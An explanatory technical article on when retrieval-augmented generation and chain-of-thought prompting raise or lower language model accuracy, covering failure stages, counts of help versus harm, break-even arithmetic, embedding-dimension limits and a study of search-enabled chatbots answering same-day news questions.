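# How retrieval-augmented generation and chain-of-thought prompting fail, and when they help

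## How retrieval and step-by-step reasoning work, and how harm is counted

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting are two ways to improve a language model's answers. RAG searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. CoT prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Both usually raise accuracy, but they also cause the model to get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. An average score shows only the net effect, so gains and losses have to be counted separately to measure this harm.

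### What a model does when it answers

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the end. It repeats this a few dozen to a few thousand times to produce an answer. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards.

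A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its parameters alone, such as the capital of Peru. This doesn't include the terms of a contract that two firms signed last week, but a model asked for them generates an answer in the same way and may well produce plausible terms.

Someone using a finished model can change the text it works from but not its parameters. RAG adds outside documents to that text, and CoT has the model add its own reasoning steps. The natural baseline for RAG is closed-book answering (no documents), and for CoT it is direct answering (no written steps).

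### Retrieval-augmented generation

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system modeled on those used in industry and studied its mistakes. One question in the paper is "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?"

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages, often called chunks, of perhaps a hundred words. One passage in this case said that the Philippines is at risk of natural disasters because of its location. Another said that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form. The second passage contains the answer but doesn't name the Philippines.

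An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores these vectors. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too and scores every passage against it, commonly with the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It ranks the passages from highest score to lowest. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each top-ranked passage and reorders the list.

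The system puts the k best passages (the "top-k") into the prompt, the text that the model will continue, along with the question and usually an instruction to answer only from those passages. Space is limited, so the system may have to drop some. The model then generates an answer one token at a time, by the same process it would use without the passages. It still has its parametric knowledge, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to prefer the passages.

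In this case, the search ranked the passage about "the country" too low to return it. The answer was geographical location, climate and topography, which is vague and leaves out the Pacific.

That is a retrieval failure, in which the system does not find the right passage. A packing failure happens one step later, when the system finds the passage but leaves it out of the prompt. Leung and colleagues describe a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search returned the passage showing that one defendant received eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cut-off, and the model named the other defendant, who had received four. In a generation failure, the evidence reaches the prompt but the model misuses it. In one example, the model was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It picked the right company but reported a cut of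 $50 million instead of $30 million because it added two figures that did not belong together.

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) includes the same three points in its earlier list of seven, drawn from a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical question-answering system. The distinction is useful because the failures need different repairs. A better generator cannot recover a passage that the search never returned, and a model that adds up the wrong numbers will still do so with a better search.

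Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much goes wrong at each stage by following 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs through a pipeline. With three passages per question and results averaged over eight settings, the search reached the right source paragraph for 77.8% of questions, the finished prompt contained the answer for 74.9%, and the model gave exactly the expected answer for 48.1%. So about 3 points were lost in packing passages into the prompt and about 27 in generation. The generation figure should be treated with caution because the model, FLAN-T5-base, was small and old, and the scoring required a match with the reference wording, so some correct paraphrases counted as errors. The losses before generation do not depend on the model.

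Leung and colleagues worked backwards from mistakes instead. They read 377 wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong:

| Earliest faulty stage | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into passages | 77 | 20% |
| Retrieval | 161 | 43% |
| Reranking | 46 | 12% |
| Generation | 93 | 25% |

The three-stage scheme doesn't count splitting as a separate stage. Errors from splitting mostly show up as failed searches, as with the typhoon passage, so by this count nearly two thirds of the errors began before packing.

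Other breakdowns differ. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributes 32.5% of its system's errors to retrieval, 31.0% to generation, and the rest to the modules that decide what to search for and when to stop. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts retrieval at 40.9% and generation at 30.9%, but it compiled those shares from more than 150 papers rather than measuring them on one system. Part of the disagreement comes from how errors are counted. If the right passage is missing and the model also makes something up to fill the gap, a rule that assigns each error to the earliest failed stage records a retrieval failure, even though a more cautious model would have declined to answer. When Leung and colleagues had a program assign the stages, its labels matched the human readers' only 57.8% of the time, and it assigned errors to the generator more often than they did. The percentages don't transfer from one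 system to another, but retrieval and generation both seem to fail often enough that fixing one leaves many errors.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation and made the original case for it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued that models that store knowledge only in their parameters are hard to update, give little insight into where their answers come from, and make things up. They therefore added a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and trained the search and the generator together (most later systems skip that training and paste passages into the prompt). To show that the system's knowledge could be replaced without retraining, they asked it about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the holders correctly with an index from the matching year,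 but 12% or less with an index from the wrong year.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the prompt contains a similar problem followed only by its answer. When the prompt also shows the working for that similar problem, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

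Worked examples can get a model to reason step by step. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also do this.

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on how models reason internally, describes that depth as the main limit on how many dependent steps a model can carry out without writing them down. Writing the steps out gets around this limit because each one becomes input for the next. By the time the model reaches the final number of apples, it has already written the 3 and has only one addition left to do.

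Wei and colleagues tested this explanation against some rivals, using Google's LaMDA model and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model solved 6.5% of the problems when answering directly and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. To check whether any extra tokens would help, they had it write a row of dots before answering, and it solved 6.4%. If the steps helped only by bringing up relevant knowledge, they should work just as well after the answer, but in that position the model solved 6.1%. When it wrote only an equation, it solved 5.4%. So in that model the gain depended on writing meaningful steps, in words, before the answer. LaMDA was weak by present standards, and these results are weaker evidence about newer systems whose training has included a great deal of written reasoning.

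Those systems are the reasoning models, which write a chain of thought by default. Developers typically train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever produced answers that pass a check. An ordinary model answers directly unless the user adds CoT to the prompt, so its direct answers can serve as the baseline for comparing results. With a reasoning model, a fair baseline requires turning the steps off or cutting them short, if the developer offers a setting for that.

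Wei and colleagues' original case for chain-of-thought prompting went beyond arithmetic. They argued that it lets a model use more computation on problems with more steps and helps people find the error when an answer is wrong. They also argued that it could apply to any task people solve through language, and that a large model needs only a few examples in the prompt and no new training. Their best-known result is on GSM8K, where eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. The same tables show that some models did worse with the technique. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6% on GSM8K, where its chains were fluent but illogical, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a set of commonsense questions.

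### How an average hides harm

A fall like GPT-3's is at least visible. Harm is harder to see when the average goes up.

Suppose a team tests a system on 100 questions, and 60 answers are right. They add retrieval, or reasoning, and test again on the same questions. Now 66 are right. The tempting reading is that the technique fixed six answers and left the others alone. Matching the two runs question by question might show this instead (the numbers are invented):

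| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The technique helped on 14 questions and harmed 8. The change in accuracy is just the difference between these counts divided by the number of questions, (14 − 8) / 100, and very different pairs give the same result. Six helped and none harmed would do it. So would 40 helped and 34 harmed, which is the most extreme case these totals allow. (Whether 14 against 8 is more than luck is a question for a significance test.)

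The 8 harmed questions are 13% of the 60 that were right before, so a user whose questions the old system handled well now loses about one answer in eight. If the team could tell in advance which questions the technique would harm, and left it off for those, it would get 52 + 8 + 14 = 74 right instead of 66. Nobody can predict this perfectly, but a good rule for when to use the technique could recover some of those 8 answers.

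Real comparisons show the same kind of churn. *RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tracks how individual questions move between "correct" and the various kinds of failure when a developer changes a RAG system. In one trial, an engineer replaced a small embedding model and reranker with much larger ones, expecting an improvement, but accuracy dropped from 59% to 55%. Many of the new failures were on questions that the smaller setup had answered correctly. In another trial, removing the text that neighbouring passages shared left accuracy almost unchanged, which hid the effect on retrieval. The search now missed less of the evidence, but more of what it found ranked too low to reach the prompt.

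### Wrong answers, unsupported answers and abstentions

Labeling answers only "right" or "wrong" also doesn't show whether the supplied documents support them. A wrong answer conflicts with the facts, while an unsupported answer makes a claim that the documents don't back up, though it may be true. Lewis and colleagues' system was still right 11.8% of the time on questions where none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. An accuracy score counts those answers as successes, but they are not much use to a lawyer who has to point to the clause that supports them.

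Step-by-step reasoning can also produce a correct answer that the written steps do not establish. In one problem that Wei and colleagues tested, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go indoors to eat. The model worked out that each group was 12 and correctly answered that 12 were left, but it never subtracted the two groups from 36.

An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement that the evidence is insufficient. Sometimes it is the best available response. Leung and colleagues asked a system how much a company had raised in December 2018, which their documents did not record. The system replied that the company had raised nothing, when the correct response would have been that it couldn't tell from the documents. Abstentions can also be mistakes. When asked what platform a travel company had introduced, the same system replied that the platform was not specified. The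 document did specify it, in a sentence that the splitting step had cut off from the passage.

The counts of help and harm therefore depend on how a test scores abstentions. Muthyam's prompt told the model to reply NOT_FOUND when the answer was missing, and exact-match scoring gives that reply zero, the same as a confident false answer. In the invented example, five of the eight harmed questions might have ended in an abstention and three in a false answer. Accuracy would be 66% whatever the split, but only the users who got abstentions would know to look elsewhere.

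## Deciding whether to retrieve

Retrieval raises a model's accuracy only when it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Whether to use it therefore depends on what share of questions the model gets wrong alone, and on how much the documents change its answers to those questions and to the ones it gets right.

### The trade-off as a formula

Call a question "known" if the model answers it correctly closed-book, and "unknown" if it doesn't. The gain is the percentage of unknown questions that retrieval turns right. The loss is the percentage of known questions that it turns wrong. Then:

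net change = (unknown share × gain) − (known share × loss)

In the invented example above, the system answered 60 of 100 questions correctly without the technique. The technique fixed 14 of the 40 wrong answers (35%) and broke 8 of the 60 correct ones (13.3%). The net change is 0.40 × 35 − 0.60 × 13.3, or 6 points, as before.

Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point. If k is the known share, then (1 − k) × gain = k × loss, so k = gain / (gain + loss). Retrieval raises accuracy when the known share is below that value and lowers it when the share is above. The example breaks even at 35 / (35 + 13.3), or about 72%, so retrieval raised accuracy for a system that knew 60%. The threshold applies only to one combination of model, search and questions, because a different model will usually have a different gain and loss, as well as a different known share.

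### A case where retrieval lowered accuracy

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested retrieval on five models small enough to run on cheap hardware, ranging from 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions, which contains factual questions from real web searches, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered with no documents, with passages from a keyword search, with passages from an embedding search, and with oracle retrieval, where the supplied passage is guaranteed to contain the answer. The main results cover the 756 questions for which the document collection held such a passage.

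The 7-billion-parameter model knew 18.5% of the questions. With the embedding search its gain was 8.0% and its loss 51.2%, so the net change was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or about −3 points. With oracle retrieval the gain rose to 14.6% and the loss fell to 41.6%, for a net change of +4.2. The same arithmetic works for two of the smaller models:

| Model size | Known share | Break-even, embedding search | Net change | Break-even, oracle | Net change |
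|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 6.7% | −1.6 | 14.9% | +4.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 10.4% | −1.9 | 21.9% | +4.9 |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 13.5% | −3.0 | 26.0% | +4.2 |

(The smallest model knew only 11 questions, too few to support a conclusion. The largest had only a 200-question check without the oracle condition, in which the embedding search lowered its accuracy from 24.0% to 17.5%.)

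Gains were low even with perfect search, which is some evidence for Pandey's conclusion that small models mainly struggle to use the passages and that better search would do little. But on these figures, replacing ordinary search with perfect search turned a net loss into a net gain for all three models.

Several features of the test also make retrieval look worse than it would in a well-built system. The collection held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the embedding search put a passage with the answer in its top five for only 16.3% of questions. Each oracle passage contained the words of the answer, but a passage can mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle failures, and some may have been correct because the passage didn't settle the question. Pandey acknowledges that some passages mention the answer only incidentally,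 though dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed the results by a point or less.

The scoring required an exact match, so a full sentence naming Canberra as the capital of Australia counted as wrong. Accepting such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle gain from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching probably also inflates the loss, because a question entered the known set only if the model's closed-book answer matched the reference's wording, and any later rewording counted as harm.

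The known set was also based on a single correct run, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge. If the model then misses that question with retrieval, the error is wrongly attributed to retrieval. Similarly, questions the model missed by chance in the first run inflate the gain. The net change is less affected because it is the difference between two overall scores.

Four of the five models ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Compression is unlikely to fully explain the worse results with retrieval, since the largest model ran at 16 bits and also did worse.

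### The same model with better documents

That largest model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers have tested with other collections. The closest comparison is *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026), which also used Natural Questions and the same embedding model but searched all of Wikipedia. Retrieval improved the answers on all three quality measures. One of these, which estimates whether the generated answer follows from the reference answer, rose from 0.442 to 0.497. With keyword search, that measure fell from 0.439 to 0.329, although the other two still rose. So whether retrieval helps the same model can depend on the quality of the search.

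In a preliminary experiment in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave the model a web search tool for French quiz questions, and its accuracy rose by 12 points. Accuracy rose as high as 98.6% in *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), which built its collection from the test questions so that each clean document stated the right answer. It fell to 27% when the documents contained factual errors.

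| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | Documents searched | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | About 2% of Wikipedia | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Dado and colleagues | All of Wikipedia | 0.442 | 0.497 |
| Mosolova and Seddah | The web | 51% | 63% |
| Yang and colleagues | Articles written from the test questions | 42.3% | 98.6% |

The rows use different questions and scoring, so only the change within each row means much.

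Even smaller models can benefit from retrieval. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), two 3-billion-parameter models improved their accuracy on answerable questions from 43.3% to 64.2% and from 35.0% to 54.2% when they could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Another language model judged the answers instead of an exact-match rule. Pandey's result is therefore better evidence about small models with poor search than about small models in general. For larger models, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) identifies search as the main difficulty. The models it tested answered more accurately when they received the right article among 20 distracting ones than when a system had to search for it among 609.

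Training can also reduce the loss. In Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a Russian language model, adding documents without the answer cut accuracy on factual questions by 30–40% of its original level. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. If Pandey's 7-billion-parameter model had lost 10% of its known answers instead of 51.2%, with the same gain of 8.0%, its break-even point would have been 44% instead of 13.5%.

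### What the instruction to use the documents does

Part of the loss comes from the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) is a study of tampering with retrieved text, but it includes baselines with untampered text. In these, a compressed Llama 3.1 8B answered 83.7% of questions correctly without retrieval and 77.6% with three retrieved passages. The difference is small, nine of 147 runs, and the 147 runs covered only 37 distinct questions about well-known facts, so its size is less clear than its cause. The prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise to reply that it did not have enough information. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without documents and replied "Not enough information" with them.

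Fasolino then supplied passages that were true but off topic. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the same questions from memory. A model that always follows such an instruction will abstain whenever the search misses, even on questions it could answer from memory. The number of correct answers lost this way depends mostly on how often the search misses.

In Fasolino's controls, running the same prompts twice, with little randomness in the choice of words, changed whether the answer was correct in only one of 147 pairs. If Pandey's models were similarly stable, lucky answers explain only a small part of their loss.

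A prompt can allow the model's own knowledge to override the retrieved documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with one that told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they looked mistaken. They tested both on 15 models, including GPT-5.6. The choice made little difference when the documents were unaltered. On one set of trivia questions, average accuracy differed by half a point or less in each of the three groups of models.

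The researchers then edited the text to support a specific wrong answer and looked at questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. The documents-first wording led the models to adopt the wrong answer more often than the softer wording did, by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three question sets. For GPT-5.6 on the trivia questions, the rate was about 20% with the documents-first wording and 8% with the softer wording. A separate check on two 8-billion-parameter models found no clear sign that the documents-first wording corrected more of the answers they had got wrong on their own.

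These results favour the softer wording when the aim is a correct answer. They don't cover searches that find nothing useful, because the unaltered text always supported the right answer. Fasolino's off-topic test suggests that the softer wording would have a larger advantage in those searches. The strict wording still suits a system whose users need every answer to come from a document.

Rewording the prompt may not stop retrieved documents from lowering a weak model's score. In Pandey's test, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% with no documents, 12.0% when told to answer from the context, and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped. Each score comes from 200 questions, so the results for the two instructions differed by one correct answer.

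### Models that already know the field

Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, compared a smaller and a stronger recent model on 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it fuses. Specialists wrote the questions, and three language models graded the answers against a rubric. Each model answered closed-book and then with evidence from two research tools that search the literature:

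| Model | Closed-book | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4 gained about 14 points, largely because it made fewer serious physics errors. GPT-5.4's changes were not statistically significant. Radha and colleagues take this to mean that retrieval helps when it fills a gap in knowledge.

The known share can't be the whole reason, since GPT-5.4 still had almost 37 points to gain. A paper probably couldn't fix many of the remaining errors. Numerical calculations were the hardest question type for every model, and graders found critical errors in more than half of even the leading models' numerical answers. A model that has the right equation but misuses it gains little from reading it again. The averages also can't show whether retrieval left most of GPT-5.4's answers unchanged or improved some and made others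 worse.

This test covered established science. A strong model has no such advantage on facts that postdate its training or on a company's private files. Live search adds 31 to 46 points on news questions.

Some questions have no answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place. A model should abstain on these, but searching can lead it to answer when it would otherwise have abstained. Half of the 1,188 questions that Xie and colleagues used were unanswerable. Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstentions on the other half from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the number of tokens per correct response, from 382 to 765, with input tokens given less weight and each search counted as 500 tokens. Search could therefore make a system less accurate overall if it gets many vague or unanswerable questions, even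 if search helps with the rest.

### Predicting when retrieval will help

A rule for when to retrieve has to work without knowing the right answer.

An early approach decided whether to retrieve based on how popular the question's subject was. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) generated 14,000 questions from a database of facts and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Ten models of the time answered more accurately when the subject was popular, and larger models improved mainly on those subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored about 15% and the much larger GPT-3 only 19%.

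Retrieval helped most with questions about obscure subjects and sometimes led large models to wrong answers about famous ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold and retrieved only below it. Their best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated every question alike, and the approach could halve the cost of using GPT-3. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the question and a page-view count. But it requires a subject with a popularity score, which a clause in a private contract doesn't have, and the right threshold changes as models learn more.

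Dado and colleagues tested a wider range of signals on two models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. They measured how each signal correlated with the benefit of retrieval, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Statistics about the words in the question were almost useless, with correlations of about 0 to 0.1. These statistics estimate how easy the search will be and contain no information about what the model knows, so the result isn't evidence against using popularity, which the study did not test. The search scores of the retrieved passages did slightly better, at about 0.1 to 0.2. A small model trained to read the question and the passages together reached correlations of up to 0.50.

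The best predictor compared two finished answers, one written with retrieval and one without, and its correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.89. This method requires the system to generate both answers first. Internal Prober needs less computation because it uses the model's internal state after the model has processed the question, once with the passages and once without, but before it writes anything. Its correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.61.

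They then let the probe choose for each question. With one of the two models and a keyword search, a stronger language model graded the results as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Probe chooses | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

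The probe recovered about 30% of the possible improvement over always retrieving on two of the sets, and 8% on HotpotQA. It made the right choice for 61% to 68% of questions, only one to four percentage points more than always retrieving would. The benefit was generally smaller with the better embedding search, because a good search leaves fewer harmful passages to avoid, and in a few cases the probe did slightly worse than always retrieving.

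The probe also needs the retrieved passages as input, so using it doesn't avoid any searches. It requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and the researchers trained it on 24,000 questions with known answers from each set. A team without that much data can still sort questions by type and always run a search for those about recent events or private files.

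## When the search misses the right document

A search can fail because the system had already split a document in the wrong place or kept an old version of it. It can also fail when the question is worded differently from the text or the answer needs facts from several documents. Embedding search also has a mathematical limit, because vectors of a fixed size cannot rank every possible set of documents at the top.

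### Splitting, wording, scattered facts and old indexes

The simplest way to split a document is by length. The system that Leung and colleagues built for English documents started a new passage every 128 tokens, with an overlap of 25. Splitting by length ignores where sentences and topics end, so it can separate a passage from the name it depends on, as in the typhoon example. An automatic classifier attributed 239 of the system's 832 wrong answers to splitting, and 207 of those to lost context of this kind. Longer passages keep more context, but they mix topics, so each one matches any single question less closely.

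Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries instead and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108, and those attributed to lost context fell from 207 to 78. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The two main kinds of search are keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. Embedding search compares meanings, so it can match a question to a passage that uses different words. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 46 short profiles of people and the things they like. BM25 was almost perfect when the question and the profile used the same word. When the researchers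 replaced words in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by about 89%, to below the scores of most of the embedding models. The score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39%.

Embedding search can also return passages that are on the right topic but lack the needed fact. Leung and colleagues asked for the year of a company's governance report. The search returned many passages from the right report, but none gave its year, and the model suggested 2018 and 2021 because the passages mentioned events from those years. A common remedy for both weaknesses is hybrid search, which runs a keyword search and an embedding search and merges the results.

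Some questions need facts from several documents. Suppose someone asks where a film's director was born, and one passage names the director while another gives the birthplace. The second passage doesn't mention the film, so it has little in common with the question, and a single search will probably miss it. A search can also fail on comparisons, even when passages about both subjects match the question. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, all the top-ranked passages were about one of them.

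Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, argue that splitting makes this problem worse by breaking the connections between passages. Their system, ThreadRAG, links passages that follow one another, have similar meanings or mention the same names. It starts from the passages that best match the question, follows their links to others, and searches again if the evidence still looks incomplete. In its best result on 2WikiMultihop, a set of questions that need several documents, its answers exactly matched the expected ones 58.8% of the time, 5.8 points above the best rival method.

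An index can also go out of date. Barnett and colleagues note that systems typically compute a passage's vector once, either during development or when someone adds the document. If the document changes later, the search keeps returning the old text until the system re-indexes the document. Adding the new version without removing the old one doesn't solve the problem, because both cover the same topic and score about equally well. In the test of political office-holders described earlier, an index from the wrong year made most of the answers wrong. Storing a date with each passage lets the search filter out old versions.

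### What a fixed-size vector cannot rank first

Weller and colleagues proved a lower limit on how many numbers a vector needs. If a search over n documents should be able to return any set of k of them, each set needs a question vector that scores its k documents above all the others. The proof requires a gap of at least g between the scores of those k documents and the scores of the rest, since rounding and noise would scramble the order of nearly equal scores. It also assumes that all vectors have length 1, as in most embedding models.

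Let A be a document that is only in the first of two different sets, and B a document that is only in the second. The first set's question vector must score A at least g higher than B, and the second set's must score B at least g higher than A. The difference between the two scores therefore changes by at least 2g from one question vector to the other. The document vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and moving a question vector changes the difference by at most twice the distance moved. The two question vectors must therefore be at least g apart.

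This means that a ball of radius g/2 around each question vector doesn't overlap any of the others. All the balls fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + g/2. In d dimensions, where d is how many numbers each vector has, comparing the volumes gives:

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 2/g)^d

With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, each extra dimension multiplies the number of document sets a search can return by at most 11. For a million documents, a search needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair. It needs at least 52 for every set of 10, 425 for every set of 100, and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

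This bound is easy to meet for a RAG system that supplies five or ten passages. It matters more for requests that combine conditions and have many correct results, such as a request for every novel that is either from 1849 or by George Sand.

The bound shows only that fewer dimensions can't work, so the number actually needed may be higher. Weller and colleagues also adjusted vectors directly to fit the correct answers, with no language model involved, and looked for the number of documents at which this failed for at least one pair. With 45 dimensions, it failed at 626 documents. Extending the trend gives a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions, but that is far beyond the data, which stop at 45 dimensions. The bound also depends on the required gap. With unlimited precision and no gap, the number of dimensions needed depends only on k, however many documents there are.

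To test real models, they built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Each question has two correct profiles, and all of the correct profiles come from a group of 46. Nearly every pair in that group is the answer to some question. The table shows recall, the share of correct profiles that reached the top 100 in the full set, or the top 2 when the search covered only the 46:

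| Search method | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic (embedding) | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 (embedding) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini (embedding) | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever (embedding) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 (keywords) | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The task is easy for a model that can read the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it received the 46 profiles in its prompt.

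The mathematical limit can't be the main reason for these failures. The formula requires only 3 dimensions for 46 documents and sets of two, and the directly adjusted vectors managed with 12, while Promptriever has 4,096. Training an embedding model on similar questions barely helped, which suggests that such models are poor at fitting a long list of unrelated facts into one vector, though Weller and colleagues also point to other weaknesses. LIMIT is deliberately extreme, since its correct answers overlap far more than those in ordinary question sets, but a product list or a staff directory could cause similar trouble. Keyword search or a reranker would help there.

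### Six chatbots and same-day news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, studied how often search fails in finished products. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the Stanford-led team collected the top articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day for each service, with five options per question. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search turned on, giving 12,600 answers.

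On average, 88.1% of the answers were correct. A smaller test used questions that contained a false premise:

| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi questions | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested |

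Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

| Cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable form | 137 | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence it had found | 123 | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization | 67 | 4.5% |
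| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two causes make up 71.5% of the errors. One example of the second is a Hindi question about what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. English-language shipping reports give 10–12%, with a different scope and date. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a website other than the BBC's. It had found a source on the right subject and didn't make the number up, but the source didn't contain the 7% figure.

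This example also shows a problem with the test. The question didn't mention the BBC or say which count it meant, so a careful person could have answered 10% too. On another question, Grok 4 lost the point for answering that the television drama *Dawson's Creek* averaged five million viewers. It had calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season, but the BBC had reported about six million. Some of the 490 errors in this group therefore reflect disagreement between sources more than a failed search.

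With search turned off, the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, a loss of 31 to 46 points depending on the chatbot. Grok 4 lost the most, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 per day on sets of 25 questions. Random guessing would score 20%, so the chatbots could still work out many answers from what they already knew about a continuing story, or by ruling out options.

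Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, and Suzgun and colleagues blame the search, which often returned English sources with different details. The test with search turned off supports this explanation. Without search, GPT-5 scored about 60% on the Hindi questions and roughly the same on the English ones. Search added only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English.

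The citations are weaker evidence because English Wikipedia, though the most cited site for Hindi questions, accounted for only 3.1% of citations. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education news, topics on which the chatbots did worse in every language. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results.

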